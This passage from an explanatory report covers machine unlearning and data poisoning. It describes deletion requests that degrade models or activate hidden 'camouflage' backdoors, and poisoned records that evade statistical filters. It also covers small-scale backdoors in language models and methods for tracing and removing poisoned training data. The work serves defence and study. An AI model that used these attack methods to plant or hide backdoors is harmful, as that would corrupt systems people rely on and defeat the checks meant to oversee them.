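Deletion requests can also do harm without a backdoor, for example by removing the records that a model needs most. Cianfarani and Cohen trained image classifiers on 25,000 photographs and deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. Accuracy was 83.2% after random deletions. It was 81.6% when the requester ranked the photographs once by their estimated contribution to accuracy and deleted the most valuable first, and 62.7% when the requester recalculated the ranking after every batch.

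This is a worst case, since the requester knew the whole dataset and could delete 36% of it. When the requester judged each photograph without knowing the rest of the dataset, the deletions did less damage than random ones, although Cianfarani and Cohen attribute this to a poor estimate of the photographs' value. The harm also depended on the unlearning method. Models that used an approximate method called SCRUB lost little or no accuracy in most tests.

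A request to remove one subject from a language model can damage the model's knowledge of another. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, attribute this to overlap in how a model represents different people, brands or concepts internally. Subjects can overlap even if they seem unrelated to a human reader. The team found subjects that overlapped with a chosen target and requested their removal without naming the target. A second language model graded answers about the target from 0 to 1. The average grade fell by 0.331, compared with 0.052 after requests of the same size about random subjects.

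The attackers in this experiment could choose from up to 100,000 subjects. A real attacker would have to persuade the provider that it had the right to remove each one it picked. The study also tested only approximate unlearning methods, which change weights the model uses for many subjects. Retraining without the requested records should do less harm, because the new model would still learn about the target from the target's own records.

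*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used chosen deletions to make models give wrong answers with plausible explanations. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters and judged whether short texts were positive or negative. The attack was more effective when the attacker could add text to the records it asked the provider to delete. When these altered requests covered 5% of the training data, the attack succeeded three times as often as adding random text. A provider that compared each request with its stored records would block this stronger version.

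Deletion requests can also expose other people's data, even when retraining is perfect. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the median, the middle value in an ordered list. Suppose a service holds five incomes (£20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000) and publishes their median, £40,000. Alice, who earns £60,000, then deletes her record. The service recalculates the median from the other four incomes, as perfect retraining requires. It uses the lower of the two middle values and publishes £30,000, so Alice learns another person's income.

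Because one could object that a median reveals someone's income even before any deletion, Cohen and colleagues constructed a task that a service can perform once under differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect what is published. They proved that if the service retrains perfectly after each deletion, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. As the dataset grows, the number of records the attacker needs can grow as slowly as one likes.

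The proof shows that imitating retraining is not enough to protect people whose data remains, but it relies on a specially constructed task and does not show that ordinary classifiers leak this much. Cohen and colleagues propose an additional requirement: someone who sees the first result and then makes deletions should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what that result and the deleted values reveal. Some existing unlearning methods meet this requirement.

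### What an attacker would need in practice

Few services let people remove their data from a trained model on demand, and Cianfarani and Cohen consider current unlearning methods unsuitable for large-scale use. But camouflage doesn't depend on such a service. An organisation that deletes records from its database and retrains every few months would activate the backdoor at the next retraining, although the attacker would have less control over the date.

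Sometimes the attacker wouldn't have to make a request. If a dataset lists web addresses and the attacker owns the website that hosts the camouflage images, taking them down keeps them out of every later download.

The amount of data the attacker must supply is a more serious obstacle. In their main neural-network tests, Di and colleagues used 1.2% of CIFAR-10 and Zhao and colleagues used 4%. Alam and colleagues used even more. One contributor could supply that share of a small crowdsourced collection or a hospital's records of a rare disease, but would struggle to do so for a large web dataset. An ordinary backdoor in a language model can take as few as 250 documents, but none of these three studies tested whether camouflage could hide such a backdoor.

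All three studies used image classifiers, mostly on very small images. Deleting some records can restore the effect of others in any model that learns from conflicting evidence, but the success rates may not carry over to other kinds of data or to much larger models.

### Defences

An organisation can start by recording who supplied each record and checking that a requester is entitled to delete it. This stops people from deleting other people's data or submitting altered copies, but not an attacker who deletes their own records. The check is difficult when a language model's provider no longer has the training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, suggest that the requester should then name only the person or subject to remove. The provider would prompt its model to find out what it has learned about that person or subject, then compile the list of things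 to unlearn, so an attacker could not hide anything in that list.

Knowing who supplied each record also makes it possible to review the records a contributor doesn't delete. In the lender's case, the contributor withdrew 60 records containing the code but left 50 others that also contain it, which is a warning sign. People can have innocent reasons for deleting only some of their records, so this pattern justifies a review but doesn't prove an attack. If an attacker spread the records over several accounts, the lender would have to look for connections between the accounts.

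Inspecting the remaining records may not be enough to find the poisoned ones. Di and colleagues found that their poisoned and camouflage images had similar statistical features, so filters that search for unusual records would miss them. A more reliable check is to train a second model without the contributor's remaining records and compare its answers with the first model's.

Processing deletion requests in batches at fixed times makes it harder for attackers to choose when to attack. It also gives them fewer chances to adjust their requests after seeing each new model, as the most damaging requester in Cianfarani and Cohen's experiment did. This protection is limited. Cianfarani and Cohen also prove that with exact retraining, an ideal requester who knows the whole dataset gains nothing from seeing the intermediate models, because they could work out the best deletions in advance. Batching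 also does not stop a backdoor from becoming active once the batch is complete.

Batching can also disadvantage honest people. In one of Cianfarani and Cohen's examples, Bob checks a model before its release and finds that it does not reveal his personal information, so he doesn't request deletion. The company then processes everyone else's deletions together and publishes the new model, which reveals that information. A second round of requests before publication would give Bob a chance to respond.

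The most direct defence is to test the model after every deletion as well as before release, because the camouflage still hides the backdoor in the original model. Once a deletion has activated the backdoor, detectors that look for an active trigger may find it, but they can still fail. Zhao and colleagues report that STRIP, one of the three detectors in the earlier study, could not reliably recognise inputs containing their trigger even after the backdoor became active.

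The deleted records can serve as a test for the backdoor. Alam and colleagues suggest examining them together with the model's outputs. In the lender's case, all 60 contain the code, so if the lender runs them through the new model before permanently erasing them, all 60 decisions will change from refusal to approval. Noise or other alterations in real camouflage records could make this change less clear.

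If a test reveals a backdoor, the lender should still honour the deletion, because the 60 refusals were never a dependable safeguard. It should also remove the 50 approvals from the training data and retrain the model, so that no remaining record links the code to a decision.

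## Finding the records behind a wrong decision

The lender can remove the 50 planted approvals only if it knows which records they are. An investigation usually starts with less information, such as one applicant's complaint about a refusal. The lender then has to find out which records are false, which ones influenced the refusal, and which ones someone planted. Each question needs its own method, because a record can fit one description without fitting the others.

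Take an applicant whom the lender refused in the district with five false defaults among its 50 records.

| Record | False? | Influenced this refusal? | Planted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid loan in the district that a clerk marked as a default | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genuine default in the district | No | Yes | No |
| Repaid loan in another district that a clerk marked as a default | Yes | No | No |
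| Correctly labelled camouflage record for another district | No | No | Yes |

The lender would miss the camouflage if it searched only for false labels, and searching only for influential records would lead it to the genuine defaults, which it should keep.

### Finding false labels

In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) look for labels that disagree with a model's predictions. A model trained on a wrong label may reproduce it, so they split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the labels of the fourth. They repeat this until every record has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

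They then set a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class among the records labelled with it. Suppose the lender has 1,000 loans. The average predicted probability of repayment is 95% among those marked "repaid", and the average predicted probability of default is 55% among those marked "defaulted". The lender compares each loan with both thresholds and counts the results.

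| Label in the data | Repayment probability at least 95% | Default probability at least 55% | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid (900) | 610 | 12 | 278 |
| Defaulted (100) | 15 | 55 | 30 |

The suspect records are the 15 loans marked "defaulted" that look like repaid ones and the 12 marked "repaid" that look like defaults. If the lender had just compared each label with the more likely outcome, it would also have flagged every genuine default with a predicted risk below 50%. There are many of these, because most loans are repaid and the model tends to predict repayment.

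The 27 suspects still need checking against bank statements, since a borrower with a good income can lose her job and default. *Confident Learning* includes a proof that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others, but real data may not meet those conditions. In tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the errors that confident learning flagged and those that people recognised. A flagged label may also be imprecise rather than wrong. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were labelled "projectile".

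The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For example, a leopard is more likely to be mislabelled as a jaguar than as a bathtub, but every leopard is equally likely to be mislabelled. Errors concentrated in one district break this assumption. The lender could not find the five false defaults with its district model, because that model gives all 50 borrowers the same default risk. The lender would need a model that also uses income or payment history.

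Confident learning can also miss poisoned records with false labels. When the lender holds back one of the four planted loans with the odd code, the model still learns from the other three that the code means zero risk. It then predicts "repaid" for the fourth loan, which matches that loan's false label.

### Measuring influence

Retraining the model without each record in turn would take one run per record, which influence functions avoid. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score of a training record z for a decision q as

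$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where L is the loss. The gradient for z gives the direction in which that record pushes the weights, and the gradient for q shows how the loss on the decision responds when the weights move. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse enlarges the estimated movement in directions where the loss is nearly flat and shrinks it where the loss is steep. A positive score means that the model would be less confident in its answer without the record.

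In the lender's model the only weight is p, which is 0.2 with the false defaults included. The gradient for a record is 2(p − y) and the Hessian is 2. For 50 records, removing one changes p by about

$$\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{1}{2}\times 2(p-y) = \frac{p-y}{50}$$

For a default (y = 1), this is a fall of 1.6 percentage points, close to the 1.63 that retraining would give. For a repaid loan, it is a rise of 0.4 points. The five false defaults and the five genuine ones have the same influence, so the lender cannot use the score to determine which to correct.

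The estimate is less accurate for groups of records. Adding the scores of the five false defaults predicts a fall of 8 points, to 12%, but retraining without them gives 11.1%.

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, too many to store or invert. Practical methods compress the gradients and replace the Hessian with something smaller, or leave it out. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applies one such method, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its pretraining data.

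Even an exact calculation would not show conclusively which records caused a wrong decision, because developers rarely train neural networks all the way to the minimum that the formula assumes, and the effect of removing one record varies between training runs. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting records.

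### How well influence scores find the source

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring sentences contain what the model learned from them. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that expressed a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and kept the cases that only the model trained with those sentences had learned. Then they checked the ten training sentences with the highest scores. For one grammatical pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten contained the fact on one collection of text, and at most 26% on Wikipedia.

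Of the Wikipedia sentences that one of the methods ranked highest, 66% mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, for example Paris but not France. These sentences may well have influenced the model, since frequent mentions of Paris make it a more likely answer. But Sindlinger and colleagues warn that someone who treated them as the source of a false claim would be blaming the wrong records. They also cite tests on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases.

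Training records are harder to trace when many of them contain the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share recovered by one tracing method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to under 10%. The share recovered by another, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A poisoning attack with 250 similar documents would probably be hard to trace for the same reason.

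Part of the problem is that the usual score averages over every word in a document, when only a few words hold the evidence. The standard loss makes this worse because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain of a word. Once the model has learned a fact well, the words it learned the fact from add little to the score. Yu and colleagues used a loss whose gradient doesn't shrink this way and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points.

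An ordinary word search did well throughout their tests because the invented names appeared in both the question and the right documents. TrackStar also did worse than a word search at finding passages that state a fact, according to Sindlinger and colleagues. Therefore, if a wrong answer contains a rare name or phrase, an investigator should search for it before calculating any influence scores.

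### Finding planted records from a model's activations

A model can give a poisoned stop sign and a genuine speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons. It recognises the genuine sign by the features of a speed-limit sign, and the poisoned one by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for this difference in the model's activations, the numbers its units compute for a particular input.

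To find poisoned records, investigators can train a model on the suspect data, run every training record through it and save the activations from the last layer before the output. Then, for each label, they compress each record's activations to ten numbers and divide the records into two clusters. In a test on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, this method separated poisoned from honest records with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the images themselves.

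The procedure always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so someone has to decide whether either is poison. A poisoned class usually splits unevenly, but the most reliable check was to retrain the model without one cluster and then use the new model to classify that cluster. If the new model classifies most of the removed "speed limit" signs as stop signs, the cluster is probably poisoned. In the digit tests, the new models classified 90% to 98% of the poisoned images as the class they had come from.

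These tests used conspicuous triggers and poisoned at least a tenth of each affected class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

### Tracing back from an observed failure

After an attack succeeds, the investigator has new evidence, an input on which the model fails. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) uses this input to rule out groups of records that did not cause the failure.

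1. For each training record, they calculate how the weights in the last layer would have to change for the model to lose what it learned from that record.
2. They divide the records into two clusters according to these changes.
3. They adjust the model so that it approximately forgets one cluster, then give it the failed input again.
4. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, they discard that cluster as innocent. They divide the remaining records again and continue until they can discard no more.

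In one test, the model originally gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91%. This rose to 98% after unlearning a clean cluster of records and fell to 0.1% after unlearning the poisoned one.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the procedure found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records, and at least 98.4% of the records it identified were poisoned. Each trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Influence functions did much worse, partly because a backdoor depends on many records together and each contributes little. Their precision and recall stayed below 69% on CIFAR-10, and the calculation for ImageNet had not finished after 15 days.

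The method also worked on clean-label poison, which is more similar to legitimate records. In one such test it needed about eleven rounds of elimination, compared with three for a false-label attack on the same kind of model. Two older defences that detect unusual records did badly on these attacks, and 42% to 66% of the records they flagged were not poisoned.

These results assume that the investigator has all the training records and has noticed a failure. In the main tests of triggers, the attackers had poisoned 10% of the training data, a far larger share than 250 documents would be in a web collection. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the procedure works less well when the training data are unbalanced. If an attacker has deleted the poisoned records or the developer never published the data, an investigator has only the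 model. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for this situation, tests methods that try to recover the trigger from the model.

None of these calculations reveals intent. Shan and colleagues tried the procedure on ordinary misclassifications and correctly found no poisoning behind them. But a clerk who mislabelled hundreds of similar records could cause the same pattern as an attacker, so the lender has to find out where the records came from to decide whether someone planted them.

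### Tracing a language model's text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that compares a language model's answer with the model's entire training data, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It is fast because it uses an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow, so it can look up a passage like a word in a dictionary. The system keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer.

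An automated judge gave the first document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. The system needs the complete training data, so outsiders can use it only with fully open models, such as the OLMo models it was built for.

Exact matching would help trace a phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy", and presumably a backdoor that issues a fixed command, but not a backdoor that produces random text. It also works less well when the text has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, on program code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first 30 to 45 percentage points less often than a rival method did.

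Researchers have also started to trace backdoors in language models from an output back to the training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, then searched for them starting from a prompt that set off the backdoor. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar, while a method based on the model's internal representations reached almost 100% precision. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes a search for the training files behind a malicious code suggestion, in which a language model judges whether a group of files contains a responsible one and the search narrows to individual files. Both methods start from a reported failure and the training data, and neither was used in a setting that resembles a search through billions of web pages.

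### What random checks can find

Random checks work well for measuring common errors. If 10% of the lender's labels are wrong, checking 400 records at random typically estimates that rate to within 1.5 percentage points. But random checks can easily miss rare records, and poisoned records can be very rare. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to create a backdoor, however large the training set was.

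Suppose that 250 poisoned documents lie among a million and a team inspects 1% of the million at random. The number it can expect to find is

$$250 \times 0.01 = 2.5$$

so on average 247.5 of the 250, or 99%, stay unknown. There is also an 8% chance (0.99 to the power of 250) that the team finds none. Suppose it wanted to leave only 100, the number that was too few to produce gibberish in the experiments. It would then have to inspect 60% of the collection. At one minute per document, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. In a collection as large as OLMo's, inspecting 1% would mean reading 32 million documents, and the expected number of finds would still be 2.5.

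The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they see. They may miss clean-label poison, and a camouflage record can look even less suspicious, because both its label and its effect on the model are correct while it stays in the data.

Camouflage also makes tracing harder. While it works, there is usually no wrong decision to trace. If the backdoor still caused an error on some input, unlearning the camouflage records would make the model more confident in the wrong answer, so the procedure of Shan and colleagues would rule those records out as a cause.

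### From one bad record to the rest

Data lineage, the documented path from a source record to every dataset and model that used it, lets a team use one poisoned record to find others from the same source. Suppose a dataset of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, all from one contributor who also supplied 1,750 honest ones. A random check of 1% of the dataset has a 92% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. The team can then review everything from that contributor, reading about 12,000 documents in total instead of a million.

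An attacker can reduce this advantage by using more accounts. With ten accounts of 25 poisoned documents each, the check has a 22% chance of exposing any given account and leads to about 56 of the 250 documents on average. With 250 accounts of one document each, finding one document would lead to the others only through some other link, such as a shared web domain or upload time.

Lineage also helps with honest mistakes. If the lender's records show who entered each payment, the lender could trace one borrower's complaint to the clerk who marked her loan as a default, and from there find the other four false defaults. Nobody has to recognise a false record by its appearance, so the method also works for clean-label poison and camouflage.

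The entries about a record's origin must be accurate and hard to alter. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker might construct a failure that the investigation traces to an innocent supplier. They therefore want a person to confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action against a supplier.

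## Whether removing the known bad records repairs the model

Once a team has a list of bad records, it can delete them and try to remove their effect on the model. This can work well if the list is complete, but if a few poisoned records are missing, even completely removing the effect of the listed records may leave a backdoor as strong as before.

### Retraining from scratch

The most reliable method is to delete the listed records from the snapshot and retrain the model from new random weights. The new model never processes those records, so its weights cannot depend on them directly. Starting from an older checkpoint, or leaving the old model's scores in the snapshot, can bring back some of the records' influence.

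Retraining costs as much as the original training. The lender can afford that, but the developer of a large language model can't repeat it for every correction. Retraining also requires the rest of the snapshot, which a company that downloaded its model doesn't have.

### Retraining one shard at a time

SISA reduces the amount of retraining by training a separate model on each shard of the data. Suppose a developer divides a million records at random into 20 shards of 50,000. The system gives the majority answer of the 20 models. To delete one record, the developer retrains one model, on 5% of the data.

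The saving shrinks when several deletions arrive together. Each deletion misses a given shard with probability 19/20, so k scattered deletions affect on average

$$20\left(1-\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{k}\right)$$

shards. Ten deletions affect about 8 shards, or 40% of the data, and 60 affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the speed-up disappeared at about three deletions per shard.

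Dividing each shard into slices shortens retraining a little more. The developer trains on the first slice, saves the weights, adds the second slice, and continues in this way. To delete a record from slice 30, the developer resumes from the weights saved just before adding that slice. For a single deletion, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average, because the later stages use the most data and the developer usually has to repeat them.

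Each model also learns from far fewer records. With 20 shards, accuracy on simple tasks fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the share of images whose correct label was among the system's five best guesses fell by about 19 points. Handling 39 deletions there was only 1.36 times faster than full retraining. Starting from a model trained on public data reduced the loss of accuracy to about four points in a test with ten shards and 100 classes.

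SISA loses most of its advantage when the poison is scattered. If an attacker's 250 documents are assigned to shards at random, all 20 shards will almost certainly contain some, and the developer has to retrain every model. Bourtoule and colleagues left poisoning out of their study because they considered their guarantee stricter than repair requires. A developer could avoid scattering one supplier's records by putting them all in the same shard. Removing them would then require retraining only one model, and until then a backdoor in that model could affect only one of the 20 votes. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest a similar grouping for people who are likely to request deletion, but warn that it may make predictions less fair.

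### Adjusting the existing weights

Approximate unlearning starts from the trained weights and is meant to reach the retrained model with less computation. The simplest version, fine-tuning, continues training on the remaining records so that new updates overwrite the old ones. The lender's district model starts with an estimate of 20%, and further training on the 45 remaining records brings it to 11.1%, the same as retraining.

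Another version uses the mathematics of influence functions to estimate the whole change in one step:

$$w' = w - H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{rest}}(w)$$

Here L_rest is the average loss on the remaining records and H is its matrix of second derivatives. At the lender's estimate of 20%, the average slope over the 45 remaining records is 0.178 and the second derivative is 2, so the step lowers the estimate by 0.089, again to 11.1%. The step is exact here because squared error with one weight is a parabola. For most other models it is only approximate.

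With simple models, a developer can cover this error with random noise and prove that the result is statistically close to a retrained model. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it, express closeness with two small numbers, ε and ζ. For any set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model}\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model}\in S] + \zeta$$

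and the same holds with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and ζ is 0, unlearning makes no outcome more than about 10.5% likelier than retraining would. For neural networks, developers can get such a guarantee by adding noise during fine-tuning.

Gradient ascent reverses training by moving the weights to increase the loss on the bad records. With the lender's five false defaults and a step size of 0.05, the first step lowers the estimate from 20% to 12%, close to the right answer. The second lowers it to 3% and the third to −6%. The loss on those records has no maximum, so the method has no built-in stopping point.

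Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, compared 100 image classifiers that had unlearned a set of photographs with 100 that the team had retrained without them. Most runs of gradient ascent, which deliberately makes a model worse on the deleted photographs, either barely changed the model or ruined it. The team attributes this to the similarity between the deleted and the remaining records. A model retrained without 1,000 randomly chosen photographs classifies them about as well as it classifies new ones. By the team's bound, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. Gradient ascent therefore moves a model away from the retrained one. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, the team proves that in some cases even the first step does this, so leaving the model unchanged would be better.

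This criticism applies most strongly to correct records. A model retrained without mislabelled records should predict different labels for them, so gradient ascent on those records at least starts in the right direction, as it does for the lender.

### When some bad records are missing from the list

All these methods treat the retrained model as the best possible result. That is correct for a privacy request, because the request specifies which records must be removed and the others are legitimate. When the goal is repair, it is correct only if the list of bad records is complete.

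If the lender finds three of its five false defaults, deletes them and retrains, the district's estimate falls from 20% to 14.9% (seven defaults in 47 records), so an incomplete list gives a partial repair. But if the lender deletes three of the four planted loans that contain the odd code and retrains, the code's weight stays at minus 30 points. The genuine loans still set the district's risk at 30%, and the one remaining planted loan is enough to produce the same weight as before.

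Goel, Prabhu and colleagues defined the problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. Their developer has inspected a random part of the training data and found a fraction

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{bad records identified}}{\text{all bad records}}$$

of the bad records. Using the trained model, the training data and the identified records, a repair method must produce correct answers on the inputs that the bad records affect, without losing accuracy on others. The team judged methods by how quickly accuracy on the affected inputs improved as α rose from 10% to 100%.

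The researchers tested two kinds of corruption. For a BadNets-style backdoor, they added a small white patch to the corner of some images and labelled those images as class zero. For the interclass confusion test, they swapped the labels on half the images in each of two similar classes, which were cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. In most settings they corrupted 1% of the training images, but the cat and dog label swap needed 10% for a clear effect.

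Besides retraining and fine-tuning, the team tested three methods. Scrub alternates between training the model to depart from its original answers on the identified records and training it to keep its original answers on the rest. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the identified records. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) estimates how important each weight is for the identified records relative to the rest, then shrinks the weights for which that ratio is highest.

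| Method | Backdoor | Confused classes | Accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images after backdoor repair | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Remains even with 80% known | Steady improvement as α rises | +0.8 points | 50 min |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly remains | Better than Scrub | +1.0 | 11 min |
| Scrub | Mostly remains | Worse than fine-tuning | +0.7 | 17 min |
| Bad Teacher | Poor result | Poor result | +0.3 | 33 min |
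| SSD | Removed with 10% known | No improvement | −8.9 | 2 min |

When the team identified 400 of the 500 poisoned images, retraining without them still recreated the backdoor from the other 100. The results were similar when the team poisoned only 0.2% of the data. The confused classes were more like the lender's false defaults, in that each additional batch of identified records brought some improvement.

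SSD removed the backdoor when given just 50 of the 500 poisoned images. In the backdoored model, a few weights had ratios as high as 800, but no ratio reached 200 in the model with confused classes. The backdoor therefore seems to depend heavily on a few weights that SSD can find. Confusion between two classes involves many weights, most of which the model also needs for other images.

SSD also worked only with certain settings, which are difficult to choose because a developer who doesn't know the correct labels can't directly measure accuracy on the affected inputs. Goel and colleagues chose settings by giving equal weight to overall accuracy and to the share of identified records whose predicted class changed.

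Both kinds of corruption are simple, and the team assumed that the identified records were a random sample of the bad ones. But an investigator who starts from a single failure may find all of one attacker's records and none of another's. The team also did not test lists that include clean records by mistake.

### When the list is complete

Retraining without the bad records solves the problem if the list of them is complete, but approximate methods can still fail. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight approximate methods, giving each one every poisoned record and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They ran the tests on a CIFAR-10 image classifier and on GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5%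 of the training data.

One attack made the classifier mislabel particular images. Another made GPT-2 give a chosen answer when a review contained a trigger word, such as "Disney". A third lowered the classifier's accuracy on all images. No method matched retraining against every attack. The table shows the results for the third attack, with 1,250 poisoned images and the full 10% budget.

| Model | Accuracy on test images |
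|---|---|
| Poisoned, before repair | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the clean images | 86.7% |
| Repaired with Scrub | 84.2% |
| Last layers fine-tuned | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from random weights | 43.3% |
| Repaired with gradient ascent | 10.0% (random guessing) |
| Fully retrained | 89.2% |

Fine-tuning worked nearly as well as retraining in this test, but it typically failed when the attack targeted particular images. Gradient ascent made the classifier useless in the same test. It did reduce the effect of the targeted attack on the classifier, but it gave no similar improvement on GPT-2. A method that removes the effect of one kind of poison may therefore not work on another, or may make the model useless.

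Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. The first is that poisoned records move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so reversing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poisoned records move the weights in directions that clean records hardly affect. The lender's odd code is an extreme case of the second. After the lender deletes all four planted loans, no remaining record contains the code, so fine-tuning leaves its weight at minus 30 points. In a retrained model, that weight starts near zero and stays there. The supporting experiments used linear and logistic regression, so they are weaker evidence about full neural networks.

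### Newer methods for incomplete lists

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between backdoors and other errors to how much the bad records resemble one another. Randomly mislabelled images share no pattern, so any missing from the list of known bad records do little damage beyond those images. The model learns the same pattern from every image with a trigger, so it can relearn that pattern from the few that remain.

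REM is designed for repairs where some bad records are still unidentified, and it aims to confine their effect to units that can be deleted. The developer adds new units to the network and pushes the old weights away from the wrong labels on the identified records. The developer then trains on the whole dataset again, sending all the identified bad records through the same path in the new units. The unidentified bad records tend to have their effect there too. Finally, the developer deletes the new units.

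The tests covered random mislabelling, confused classes and a backdoor, with 10% to 100% of 1,000 bad CIFAR-10 images identified. On average, models repaired with REM correctly labelled 81% of the bad images, compared with 54% after retraining and 35% with no repair. Accuracy on ordinary images was about 90% with all three approaches. Potion, a method designed for triggers, averaged only 53% on ordinary images, largely because it badly damaged models with other kinds of error. REM is therefore a safer choice when a developer doesn't know what kind of error the records contain, although the evidence comes from image classifiers and the method needs the full training set.

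Sometimes the bad records are deleted before the repair begins, for example because a company promptly honoured a deletion request. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case called RELOAD. At the end of training, the developer saves the total gradient, which is the sum of the gradients of all the records. After a deletion, subtracting the gradients of the remaining records from that total gives the gradient of the deleted ones. In the lender's model, the saved total is 0 and the gradients of the 45 remaining records add up to 8, so those of the five deleted records add up to −8. RELOAD then takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the weights that seem most closely tied to the deleted records, and fine-tunes on the rest.

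In a test with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, RELOAD restored high accuracy on the affected images when the team had identified only ten of the poisoned ones. This is surprising because the fine-tuning data still contained the other 90, and a few such images can be enough to restore a backdoor. With only 100 poisoned images in the test, the result may not hold for larger attacks. RELOAD also requires storing one number for every weight in the model. On a language model with 7 billion weights, it removed 1% of a set of fictitious authors in eight minutes, but removing 5% or 10% damaged the model's other abilities.

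Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, need none of the original training data. A developer who knows the trigger adds it to a small set of other images, gives them the attacker's label, and briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. This strengthens the backdoor in the copy. The change in the weights gives an approximate direction for the backdoor, and the developer moves the original model the opposite way:

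$$w_{\text{repaired}} = w - a\,(w_{\text{copy}} - w)$$

The developer chooses the smallest a that reduces the attack success rate on those images to 1%. The method nearly eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy that models had lost through wrong labels. It suits a company that has an incident report but not the training data, as long as the report identifies the trigger or the kind of labelling error.

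### Why forgetting a false fact does not teach the true one

Unlearning a false statement makes the wrong answer less likely but adds no evidence for the right one. This hardly matters when there are only two classes. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* includes a test on medical scans labelled by whether they show cancer in a lymph node. The unlearning method Scrub removed a backdoor in that test even though few of the poisoned scans had been identified, because moving the model away from one label moved it towards the other.

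Suppose a model asked for Nelson Mandela's birthplace gives the United States a probability of 70%, South Africa 10%, and every other country at most 5%. If unlearning reduces the probability for the United States to zero and the rest grow in proportion, South Africa rises to 33% and becomes the model's answer. If the model had never learned much about Mandela, another country could easily become its answer instead.

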